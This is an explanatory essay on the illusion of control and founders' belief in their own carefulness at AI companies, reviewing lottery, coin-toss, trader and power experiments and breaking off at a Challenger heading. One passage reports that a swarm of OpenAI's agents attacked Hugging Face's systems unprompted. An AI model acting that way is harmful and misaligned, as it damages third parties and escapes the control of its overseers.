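# Illusion of control and belief in one's own carefulness among builders of dangerous technology

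## What AI founders claim about their own carefulness

The illusion of control is the belief that one has more influence over an outcome than one really does. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, along with people's related beliefs that they perform better than they do, are more honest or safer drivers than the average person, and are much less biased than others. Most of the experiments involve students, games of chance and questionnaires. These beliefs matter more when someone runs a hazardous system and a misjudgement could harm other people.

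AI is unusual in that several people who feared it could be catastrophic have, since 2010, founded companies to build it. In May 2023 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and all three continued to build it. The usual reason is that the technology is coming anyway, so people who take the danger seriously should be among those who build it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, states this argument plainly. It describes Anthropic's position as peculiar, because the company is developing a technology it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history. It calls this "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the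 front than to leave that place to developers who care less about safety.

The bet works only if the people making it are more careful than the others, and they are the ones vouching for that. Psychological research is some reason to discount what people say about their own virtues, but it can't settle whether any one founder's claim is true. Most drivers may overrate their driving, for example, but some of them are still excellent.

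Frontier AI companies train models at or near the most capable level of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the clearest examples in late 2026. For such companies, carefulness includes testing, security, restraint and readiness to stop altogether. Testing means finding out, before customers get a model, what it can do and how it behaves when it has no reason to think anyone is watching. Security means keeping thieves and saboteurs away from the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Restraint means giving up a release, a capability or some speed. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic names security, safeguards against dangerous use, alignment (getting models not to cause harm of their own accord) and public policy as the areas where its preparedness most needs to improve. A company can work hard in all of those areas without slowing down. Restraint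 requires a greater sacrifice, and outsiders can't observe readiness to stop until a company has a reason to stop.

### Three claims in one

"Better us than them" combines three claims, some of which can be true while others are false. The relative claim is that a builder is more careful than its rivals. The absolute claim is that the builder is careful enough for the danger it creates. The total-risk claim is that the builder's presence makes the world safer.

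Suppose four companies are building advanced AI, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over the next decade. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. A fifth company, Larch, then opens with more careful founders and a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Larch's relative claim is true, because it is half as likely as each of its competitors to cause one. Its absolute claim is false by ordinary standards, since nobody would license a power station with a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe. Its total-risk claim is also false, because its entry raises the chance of at least one catastrophe to 1 − (0.9⁴ × 0.95), or about 38 per cent. If competition from Larch also hurries the other four, raising each one's risk from 10 to 11 per cent, the total rises to about 40 per cent.

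Larch could still lower the total risk. If it drove one of its four rivals out of business and took its place, the total would drop to about 31 per cent. If all four stayed, Larch would have to influence them enough that each cut its risk from 10 per cent to below roughly 8.8 per cent before the world was safer than it had been without Larch. Larch might also build AI that defends people against other companies' AI. Nobody knows the real numbers, and real companies' risks are not independent. But whether a company lowers the total risk depends almost entirely on what it does to the rest of the field, and its founders' conscientiousness is weak evidence about that.

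In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's founding idea: a company that built carefully could reduce the overall risk from AI, compared with a world in which the company did not exist. It could do this by influencing rivals, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, he says, and its responsible practices attract good staff, so competitors have to match them. When a candidate accepts an offer because of one of these practices, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice soon afterward. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

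The hiring story comes from the person with the most at stake in it, and "more interested" is not a measured drop in anybody's risk. Still, even CA23 (2026), who calls the strategy deeply flawed in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, lists among the arguments in its favour that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 also gives the relative claim some support, finding Anthropic's models plainly less prone to everyday misbehaviour than OpenAI's. But CA23 thinks the plan is to race ahead and then use the lead for safety research, and expects that lead to be less than a month.

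Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is a claim about what is possible, not about whether Anthropic's present precautions are enough, and people who think well of the company have said they are not. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and is quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He believes that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and is not clearly on track to have one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the general point in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), a post on the company's conduct, writing that one can "be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient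 to meet the moment".

### The companies in order

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when hardly anyone else was openly trying to build human-level AI. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. He described the danger without comparing DeepMind to anyone, because it had few rivals. When Google bought the company in 2014, press reports said the founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale, evidently because they wanted some check on the new owner.

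OpenAI began partly out of distrust of Google. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk has said in interviews that he helped to start OpenAI because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take the danger seriously enough. The public announcement that December was gentler and named no rival. OpenAI (2015) wrote that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for all above its own self-interest, and that it hoped to become one. The reason it gave was that, as a non-profit, it had no duty to earn a return for anyone. That reason held for about three years, until OpenAI set up a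 for-profit arm in 2019.

*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's founding press release on the day it came out. In that copy, OpenAI wants AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website the sentence now ends "as possible", and the page doesn't explain the difference. Little can be concluded from one adverb, but it does show that dated copies are more reliable evidence of a founding claim than a company's current website.

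Anthropic was founded in response to OpenAI, much as OpenAI had been founded in response to Google. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, started it in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees say the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some add that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part. These accounts are recollections from five years later.

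Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) justifies the company's existence on research grounds. It argues that some dangers might appear only in very capable models and some safety methods work only on large ones, so somebody who puts safety first must have such models to study. Anthropic acknowledged that safety research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology, but said too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It promised outside evaluation and public commitments to build models past certain capability thresholds only if safety standards could be met. It has since revised those commitments. It also described a pessimistic scenario in which the safety problem has no solution. In that case its job would be to prove this and sound the alarm, and it said it should act as though this scenario might be the real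 one until the evidence showed otherwise. Anthropic acknowledged possible bias in its forecast of rapid progress ("Perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development"), but did not extend that doubt to its own carefulness.

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the month he signed an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. He had fallen out with OpenAI by then, and in an April interview he complained that it had become a closed, profit-seeking company that trained its models to be politically correct. In July he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not look realistic, so xAI would try to build it well. He thought xAI's product would be safer because an AI that wanted above all to understand the universe would find humans too interesting to destroy. His argument was about the AI's design and included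 little about testing or restraint.

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. He had co-written OpenAI's 2015 announcement and had voted in November 2023 to dismiss Altman as chief executive. The launch statement did not mention OpenAI, so the founders' distrust of it is an inference, though an easy one. They promised a single product and insulation from short-term commercial pressure, and said they planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

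Most of the later companies were founded out of distrust of earlier ones, and three of them came out of OpenAI. What the founders distrusted varies. A commenter in *evhub's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all arose in large part because their founders worried that other people would reach human-level AI first and impose their values on the world. That worry is about who holds power, and a founder could have it while being no more careful than anyone else. The commenter thought it was a major cause of reckless racing. Each founder may sincerely believe that their company is more careful than every other, but at most one of them can be right at any given time.

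### Racing more safely, and slowing down together

By 2026, critics were quoting a standard short form of the argument. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) writes that company leaders acknowledge a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and excuse themselves on the ground that they can't stop the train but can "race more safely than the competition". So8res is the forum name of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the building of superintelligence. Soares has no confident answer on whether it is moral to build under such conditions, but he argues that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to change the conditions, and that Anthropic's leaders are not fulfilling it.

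In the autumn of 2026, AI leaders began to say that one company's carefulness was not enough. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". He added that no lab, including OpenAI, had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but that broader measures were required, such as mandatory safety standards enforced by outside auditors or governments.

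The same essay shows why people who reason this way find it hard to hold back alone. Pachocki recalls that OpenAI sought enormous computing power from about 2017 because its researchers thought there was no other way to be at the frontier and influence what AI did to the world. It now directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because he believes that is the only way to stay at the frontier. He immediately adds that he does not think greatly accelerating this research is the right collective choice. If influence depends on being at the frontier, a company that wants to keep its influence can take only those precautions that don't make it fall behind.

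Amodei reached a similar position a week later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower progress in capabilities and proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone, by giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. The second, common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, would need the whole industry and in places the help of governments. The third would need agreement between countries. Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei warned against treating this attack, the worst recent incident, as one company's failure. He wrote that Anthropic had had milder incidents of its own, and that every frontier company should act as though the attack had happened to it.

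Altman told OpenAI's staff that month that the company was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. At the end of November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted the labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). On the same day, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Landymore (2026) reports the delay in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* and is somewhat sarcastic about Altman's power to act on his own concern.

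These leaders say that acting alone does not suffice, but none says that a company can do nothing alone. Anthropic's delay is a small example of what one company can do. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, goes further in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic has escaped an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. If he is right, the founders' characters affect the outcome less than the original argument implies, because even a careful founder has to keep up with competitors.

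### Belief and public relations

Many people don't take the founders at their word. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who see Anthropic's announcements as scare-mongering for the sake of marketing. It points out that the company called one model too dangerous to release and two months later sold a version of it with guardrails. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Axios, says technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), published in the same month that Anthropic sold shares to the public, attacks the firm's safety reputation as branding.

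Others think the belief is sincere. White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, reproduces a passage whose writer thinks the safety justifications work because Anthropic doesn't see them as justifications. In this writer's view, the company really believes that it alone is worried enough, and that belief excuses one decision after another.

Overconfidence and the illusion of control are errors of belief, so they don't explain a founder who privately doubts that their company is careful but says otherwise to please investors. That founder is misleading people, and experiments on self-assessment don't apply. Motivated reasoning is an intermediate case, in which someone reasons towards the conclusion they would like to reach and ends up sincerely believing it. Founders' essays and interviews look the same from outside in all three cases. Private remarks that surface later, like Altman's 2015 email,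 are somewhat better evidence than public ones, though he sent that email to a man whose money and support he wanted. It is harder still to say what a company believes, because its thousands of employees don't all think alike. Hubinger and Amodei, for example, work for the same company and sound quite different.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, considers what would follow if Amodei's concern were genuine, and still asks who should set the pace, since Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. Amodei's sincerity would not answer that question, because it is about power.

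### Three ideas from the research

The psychological evidence on such beliefs uses a few technical notions that are easier to meet in advance.

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. If a forecaster says "90 per cent" on a hundred occasions and ninety of the events happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If seventy happen, the forecaster is overconfident. Measuring calibration takes many judgements. Nobody can score a founder's claim that the company would stop in time, because it is a single claim and the situation has not yet arisen. A founder's smaller predictions about release dates, test results or security targets could provide a record if there were enough of them.

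Effect size is a measure of how big a difference is, as opposed to how sure researchers are that it exists. The commonest version, Cohen's *d*, takes the difference between two averages and divides it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores are bell-shaped and *d* is 0.5, about 69 per cent of the higher-scoring group score above the other group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. A medium effect therefore leaves many exceptions, which is one reason a bias in the average person is only weak evidence about any particular person.

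A replication repeats an earlier study with new participants. Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypothesis, sample size and method of analysis before they collect any data. Without it, they can try many analyses and report the one that worked. Twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one. Journals also prefer positive results, so small studies that overestimate an effect by chance are more likely to be published than those that find nothing. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies. Of the originals, 97 had reported a statistically significant result, but only about 36 per cent of the replications did, and their effects were on average about half the original size. A preregistered replication with a large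 sample therefore deserves far more weight than a famous first experiment.

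## The illusion of control in experiments

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined it as an "expectancy of a personal success probability inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant", meaning that people overestimate their chance of success. Many psychologists now use the term for people's mistaken belief that they influence an outcome. An experimenter can ask people how likely they are to win without learning whether they think they influence the result, and much of the later argument about Langer's work concerns this difference.

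Optimism doesn't require belief in one's own influence. A farmer who expects a wet spring is an optimist, but he has an illusion of control only if he thinks his ploughing brings the rain. Superstition is harder to separate from the illusion of control because some superstitions involve it. Someone who carries a lucky charm to the casino believes that their own action helps, which is a kind of illusion of control. Psychologists use the term passive superstition for beliefs such as a horoscope reader's trust that the stars settle the matter. A founder of an AI company who expects advanced AI to be harmless by its nature is an optimist, while one who expects the company's own tests to keep it harmless is making a claim about control, which may be true or an illusion.

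### Langer's experiments

In a game of skill it makes sense to choose one's own equipment, practise, get involved and assess the opponent. Langer predicted that people would grow more confident when a game of pure chance included choice, familiarity, involvement and competition, although nothing they did could improve their chances.

In her first study, people cut cards against an opponent and bet on the result. The opponent acted confidently with some of them and nervously with others. Nerves have no effect on which card a person draws, but people bet more against the nervous opponent.

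In the famous second study, office workers paid $1 for a lottery ticket, a card with a picture of a football player on it. Twenty-seven of them picked their own card. The experimenter gave another 26 people cards that matched the ones the first group had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter asked people how much they would sell their tickets for. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. In *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, Clark and Wohl (2021) describe this study and trace how it led to much of the later thinking about gambling.

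In the last of the six studies, people did not choose their lottery numbers. Some learned their three numbers one at a time over several days, and others learned all three at once. On the day of the draw, Langer offered everyone a swap for a ticket in another lottery with plainly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over several days, 64 per cent kept the worse ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others. This result is more worrying than the one about ticket prices, because the people who kept their tickets turned down better odds.

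In her review *Illusions of Control* (1999), Suzanne Thompson suggests that people might make such mistakes because they judge their control by a rule of thumb, asking whether they intended the outcome and whether they can see a connection between it and what they did. The rule works well for light switches but badly for a disconnected "close door" button in a lift. The passenger wants the door to close and sees it close after pressing the button, although it would have closed anyway.

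### Does choosing create the illusion?

For decades, textbooks treated Langer's lottery result as settled. Stefan and David's *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013) pooled the experiments on the illusion and found an average effect of 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). But the experimenters had measured the illusion in so many different ways that Stefan and David thought the results might reflect several different phenomena.

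Pooling published studies leaves out the ones that never reached a journal, and researchers had been failing to reproduce Langer's effects for years. Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to find them with coins and dice. None of the four experiments that Anton Kühberger and three colleagues ran in 1995 reproduced them. Kühberger's team also reported finding no replication of the lottery study in their field. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, quotes them. *Click'n'Roll* (Filippin and Crosetto, 2016) reported no evidence of the illusion in an experiment with real payoffs.

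The largest test was *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021), which reported 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people. The researchers fully expected to find the effect when they began. One of their objections to earlier work was that Langer's measure, a high selling price, doesn't show that people think their ticket is more likely to win. People may like the football player they picked, or dread how they would feel if they sold a winning ticket they had chosen themselves.

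Klusowski and colleagues tested more directly whether choosing makes people more confident. In the first seven experiments, people either chose lottery numbers or colours or received them at random, and then rated their chances, bet part of a small bonus, or did both. The choosers were no more confident and bet no more. The groups were large, and the 95 per cent intervals for the effect of choice never went above 0.35, well short of the 0.62 average (which covers other causes of the illusion besides choice). The researchers also checked that their measures could detect a difference. When some numbers really did have better odds, people who could choose bet 25 cents on average and the others bet 20, but both groups bet 18 when all the numbers had the same odds.

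Something like Langer's effect appeared only when the researchers asked people for exact probabilities. In one of these experiments, a dollar was in one of three identical boxes. People who picked their own box gave it a 35.6 per cent chance of holding the money, and people who received a box at random gave theirs 32.1 per cent. The difference came from a minority, since 76 per cent of participants rated their own box no better or worse than chance.

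Klusowski and colleagues attribute the difference to what people believed before they chose. Suppose 100 people look at the boxes. Eighty of them think each box has a one-in-three chance, and 20 think the middle one has a 50 per cent chance and the others 25 per cent each. If everyone may choose, the 20 all take the middle box, and people's average estimate for their own box is (80 × 33.3 + 20 × 50) / 100, or 36.7 per cent. If the experimenter hands out the boxes at random, only about a third of the 20 get the middle one, and the average is 33.3 per cent. The choosers look more confident, even though choosing did not change anyone's beliefs.

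This explanation can be tested against Langer's by looking at the box each person rates highest, whether or not it is theirs. If choosing creates an illusion, people who have just chosen should give a higher top rating. They did not in the last two experiments. In one, the average top rating was 39.9 per cent among people who had not yet got a box, 38.4 among those who had chosen one and 39.7 among those who had received one at random. In the other, the figures were 38.0, 37.3 and 40.6. A sizeable minority thought from the start that some boxes were likelier than others, even though the researchers had told them that every box had an equal chance.

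Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people in the United States. They counted how many gave the boxes unequal chances: 22.0 per cent of those who had chosen a box, 22.2 per cent of those who had received one at random, and 20.7 per cent of those who answered before getting a box. Comparing the first two groups, they calculated a Bayes factor of 50 in favour of no difference, meaning that the data were 50 times more probable if choosing a box had no effect than if it had one.

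Passive superstition did predict the false beliefs. Monson and colleagues gave people a questionnaire about things like horoscopes, palm lines and fate, and each extra point on it raised the odds of a lopsided answer by about 9 per cent. Gamblers with the most serious problems were also more likely to give lopsided answers. People who gambled without problems were less likely to give them than people who didn't gamble.

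Clark and Wohl accept that choosing alone changes very little, but they wonder whether Klusowski and colleagues have refuted a cruder theory than Langer's. Lottery players pick family birthdays because they already think those numbers are special. Clark and Wohl see choice as one of several things that can amplify a half-magical feeling that there is more to the game than chance. That is a fair description of lottery players, but the last two box experiments tested for this amplification and did not find it.

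Their doubt is more convincing for the other factors on Langer's list. Neither team tested competition, familiarity or long involvement, and both used tasks that took only minutes, with prizes of a dollar or so. Neither repeated the study in which people became attached to their numbers over several days.

The experiments on choice give critics of the AI companies little support for arguing that founding a company makes people feel in control of AI because they chose to do it. The results fit better with the account that people who already think they can build AI safely are the ones who decide to build it. On that account, the belief may still be false, but the decision to found a company did not create it. But anyone who runs such a company for years gets plenty of involvement, familiarity and competition, and we can't learn the effects of those from the box experiments.

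### Early wins

Langer published another experiment in 1975, with Jane Roth, that has held up better. Participants guessed the results of 30 coin tosses, which the experimenters had rigged so that everyone guessed exactly 15 correctly and only the order varied. One group had most of its wins early, another had most late, and a third had them spread throughout. Afterwards, the early winners rated their ability to predict coin tosses higher than the other two groups rated theirs. One explanation is that people like to see themselves as competent, so they focus on the early successes and attribute the later failures to luck.

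Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated the experiment online with 289 people, using the original sequences of wins and losses and the same five questions. The early winners remembered about one and a half more correct guesses out of the 30 than the late winners did, and they expected to get nearly six more right in the next 100. They also gave higher estimates of how well they would do if distracted. They did not expect more improvement from practice than the late winners did. On the most direct question, how good they were at predicting outcomes like these, the difference between the groups was too small to be sure of.

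The effect was just under 0.4 for the three questions that showed a difference, compared with 0.89 in an earlier pooled estimate from four studies with 312 people in all. Eben and colleagues had set a Bayes factor of 10 in advance as the threshold for decisive evidence, and none of their five comparisons between early and late winners reached it. They think the online setting may have weakened the effect. In the original study, a person tossed a coin in front of the participants, who might have thought they could pick up some cue, whereas few people expect to outguess a computer.

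The team counts the result as a replication, which seems right, though the evidence was moderate. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this attempt as successful. It lists a second paper by the same team as mixed, although early winners overrated themselves in that study too. That paper was mainly about how people speed up after a loss.

### Errors in both directions

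Most of these experiments gave people no control at all, so anyone who misjudged their control could only overestimate it. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, also tested people who had some control. As Collins (2016) describes the experiment in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the researchers varied how often the click worked. Participants overestimated their control when the click worked never or 15 per cent of the time, underestimated it when the click worked 85 per cent of the time, and judged it correctly when the click always worked. Gino and colleagues concluded that people estimate their control imperfectly but have no general tendency to overestimate it, and that earlier researchers had studied only situations in which an imperfect estimate is bound to be too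 high.

A little algebra shows why imperfect estimates err in this pattern. Let C be the control a person really has, on a scale from 0 to 100, and let P be what they would guess if they knew nothing about the situation. After some experience, their estimate E lies somewhere between the two:

E = wC + (1 − w)P

The weight w runs from 0, for someone who has learned nothing, to 1, for someone who knows exactly how much control they have. Subtracting C gives the error:

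E − C = (1 − w)(P − C)

Under this formula, people overestimate their control when it is lower than their first guess and underestimate it when it is higher, and the error shrinks as they learn more. With P at 50 and w at 0.7, someone with 15 per cent control will estimate 25.5, and someone with 85 per cent control will estimate 74.5. The formula is too simple, because the same numbers give an estimate of 85 for someone with complete control, whereas real people judged that case correctly, probably because a person whose every click works has very little left to be unsure about. But the formula does show that people can overrate their control without any wish to feel powerful, if they are poorly informed and start from a guess that is too high.

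The paper on control calls for caution because Francesca Gino co-wrote it with two other researchers. In 2023 Harvard Business School, where she was a professor, concluded after an internal investigation that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025. She denies falsifying data and has sued the university. The suspicions became public through Data Colada, a blog about research methods that Simmons, one of the three researchers behind the 17 choice experiments, writes with two colleagues.

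Some of Gino's collaborators have since set up Many Co-Authors, a project in which co-authors report who collected the data for their joint papers. In the entry for *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, Don Moore says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all three studies and handled all the data files. He says he has never had access to the raw data and isn't sure whether he has what he would need to reproduce the published results. Zachariah Sharek gave no answers. This doesn't show that anything is wrong with the paper, but neither co-author has vouched for the original data.

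Moore also reports that he and others have directly replicated the second study, with a preregistered plan and open data, and that the results largely match the originals. This is the most useful evidence here because it doesn't depend on any file that Gino touched. A replication by people with no stake in the idea would be better still, since Moore was one of the original authors.

There is plenty of other evidence that people overrate their control, but less that they underrate it. A 2012 meta-analysis by Moore and Fresco (a different Moore) compared depressed and non-depressed people's judgements of their own control. According to *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample*, both groups overestimated it, with effects of 0.53 and 0.60. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy had already found that people both overrate and underrate their own performance,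 and traced both errors to imperfect information. That work did not involve Gino, but it concerned performance rather than control. We can be fairly confident that people overrate their control when they have little, and somewhat less confident that they underrate it when they have a lot.

### What this predicts for an AI company

An AI company influences what happens to it, so it is more like a poker player than someone with a lottery ticket. Clark and Wohl note that poker players, sports bettors and stock traders overestimate their skill, but they don't regard this as an illusion in Langer's sense, because some of the skill is real. Similarly, an AI company has a great deal of control over some things and very little over others.

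No one has run these experiments on AI companies. A company's decisions, unlike a student's mouse clicks, pass through many people, some of whom will disagree. The stakes are also larger. Klusowski and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Dunn and Wilson that found the illusion more readily when people played for 50 cents than for $5. Larger stakes might therefore weaken the illusion, but $5 is a poor guide to how people behave when billions of dollars or many lives are involved.

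A company has most control over which tests it runs, how long it spends on them and when it releases a model, and it knows that it makes these decisions. The research predicts that the company will tend to slightly underestimate how much choice it has. Leaders who justify building AI by saying they can't stop its development may be making this mistake about their own company's part in it. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model suggests that there was some room to wait. But a company may also feel that it has no choice because that belief is convenient for anyone who wants to release a product. The participants who clicked the mouse in the experiments had nothing to gain from feeling powerless, so we can't tell from their error which explanation applies to a chief executive.

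Developers choose a new model's data and training methods, but they discover much of what it can do only after they have trained it. Anthropic's early case for building large models was that some dangers might not appear in smaller ones. A developer therefore has only partial control over a model's behaviour, and probably least over its newest abilities. The prediction is that the developer will overrate this control, and that the error will shrink as its methods of examining models improve, because better methods raise w. The same applies to control over whether a test catches a problem, since a company can order a test but can't guarantee that it will be a good one.

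Like the participants who won early in the coin-toss experiment, a developer whose first several models behaved well may come to trust its own foresight too much. The comparison isn't exact, because a run of well-behaved models is some evidence of real skill. That evidence is weaker when the next model is much more capable than the earlier ones, which is when a company would most like to rely on it.

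A company has least control over its rivals, and the predicted overestimate of control matters most to the founders' argument there. Amodei's story about job candidates has both of the features that Thompson describes, since he meant rivals to take more interest in a safety practice and can see a connection between their interest and the candidates' messages. The influence may well be real, but nobody observed what those rivals would have done without the messages, and their own incidents, employees and legislators were pushing them the same way. The research doesn't show that Anthropic has no influence, but it gives reason to expect that people in Amodei's position will, on average, overestimate it.

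The size of the overestimate depends partly on P, the guess a person starts from. In the laboratory, P might be near the middle of the scale. Founders of successful companies have usually seen many of their plans work, so their first guess may be closer to 80 than to 50, and someone who starts from 80 will tend to overestimate any control that is really below 80. Nobody has measured this in AI founders, and some of them may have learned from their failures to start lower.

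Even a modest error could reverse the conclusion of the founding argument. Larch, the imaginary fifth company, made the world safer only if it brought each rival's risk below roughly 8.8 per cent. Suppose its founders believe their example has cut that risk to 8.5 per cent, which would justify starting the company. If the true figure is 9.2 per cent, the world would have been safer without Larch.

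## Belief in control among people who run hazardous systems

People who run hazardous systems usually have real skill and may die if they misjudge, unlike laboratory subjects guessing coin tosses. They also see the results of many of their decisions. We might expect all this to cure the illusion of control, but Thompson's review *Illusions of Control* finds the illusion most likely where people are personally involved, are familiar with the task, know in advance which outcome they want, and focus on success. Anyone who has spent years building a dangerous machine meets all four conditions, so we need evidence from working professionals to tell whether they have the illusion.

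### Managers, traders and power

March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, reviewed studies of executives and concluded that they paid little attention to estimates of probability and that their choices depended heavily on which performance targets they had in mind. Decision theorists, by contrast, describe a risky option as a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, and hold that a sensible chooser considers the average outcome and how widely the outcomes spread. The managers also distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling, because they thought they could improve a business risk through skill, information and further work, while a gambler accepts the odds as they stand.

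Managers have some reason to believe they can influence the odds, since a new product's success does depend on the people making it. But a manager who believes this can easily dismiss an unwelcome estimate as applying only to less able people. Anthropic calls its own strategy "a calculated bet", although the case for the bet is that the company's care will change the odds. March and Shapira described how managers think, and didn't test whether the managers were wrong about their own influence.

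*Trading on illusions* (Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues, 2003) tested belief in control among 107 people who work in finance. The participants watched a line on a computer that moved like a share price. The researchers told them that pressing certain keys might affect the line, although the keys did nothing, and afterwards asked how much influence they had had. According to the blog Daily Speculations, some traders realised that the line's course was fixed in advance, while others were convinced that they had full control.

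Traders with a stronger illusion of control tended to earn less, and their managers tended to rate their contribution to profit lower. The study found no such link with ratings of risk management, analytical ability or people skills. Professional experience therefore does not remove the illusion from everyone. The study does not establish whether the illusion caused the poorer results. Traders who mistake luck for insight may be slow to learn from losses, but less able traders might also be worse at noticing that the keys in the study's task do nothing.

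The result for risk management matters most for judging a builder's carefulness, but it is hard to interpret. Traders with strong illusions of control may have been as careful as the others, or they may have been less careful in ways their managers couldn't see. In that case, a founder's colleagues may not be able to see the founder's carelessness either.

The sample included 52 traders, 40 trader managers and 15 senior managers from four investment banks in London, according to a summary of the study by the investment firm Alpha Architect (2014). Authority over others might itself strengthen the illusion of control. The Association for Psychological Science's *Power and the Illusion of Control* describes four experiments in which Nathanael Fast, Deborah Gruenfeld and two colleagues tested this. In some, people wrote about a time when they had power over someone else. In another, the researchers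 assigned people to be managers or subordinates. In both kinds of experiment, people with a sense of power believed they had more control over outcomes that they could not affect. The researchers also found that this belief accounted statistically for part of the link between power and optimism, self-esteem and readiness to act.

In one experiment people could win money on the roll of a die, and those who had recalled having power were more eager to roll it themselves. Klusowski and colleagues' objection to Langer's lottery applies here, because someone may like rolling a die without thinking that they roll it better. The questions about control avoid that objection. The experiments date from 2009, before preregistration was common, and one large preregistered replication would be better evidence than all four. The power also lasted only minutes and came from the experimenter. A founder has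 usually held power for years and got it partly by being right about something, which might justify some of the founder's confidence or might make the effect stronger.

The Association adds that the heads of the largest American companies routinely overestimate how much profit they can make from mergers. That may be true, but the experiments don't show it, and none of the participants was running a hazardous system.

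### Challenger: two estimates of one machine

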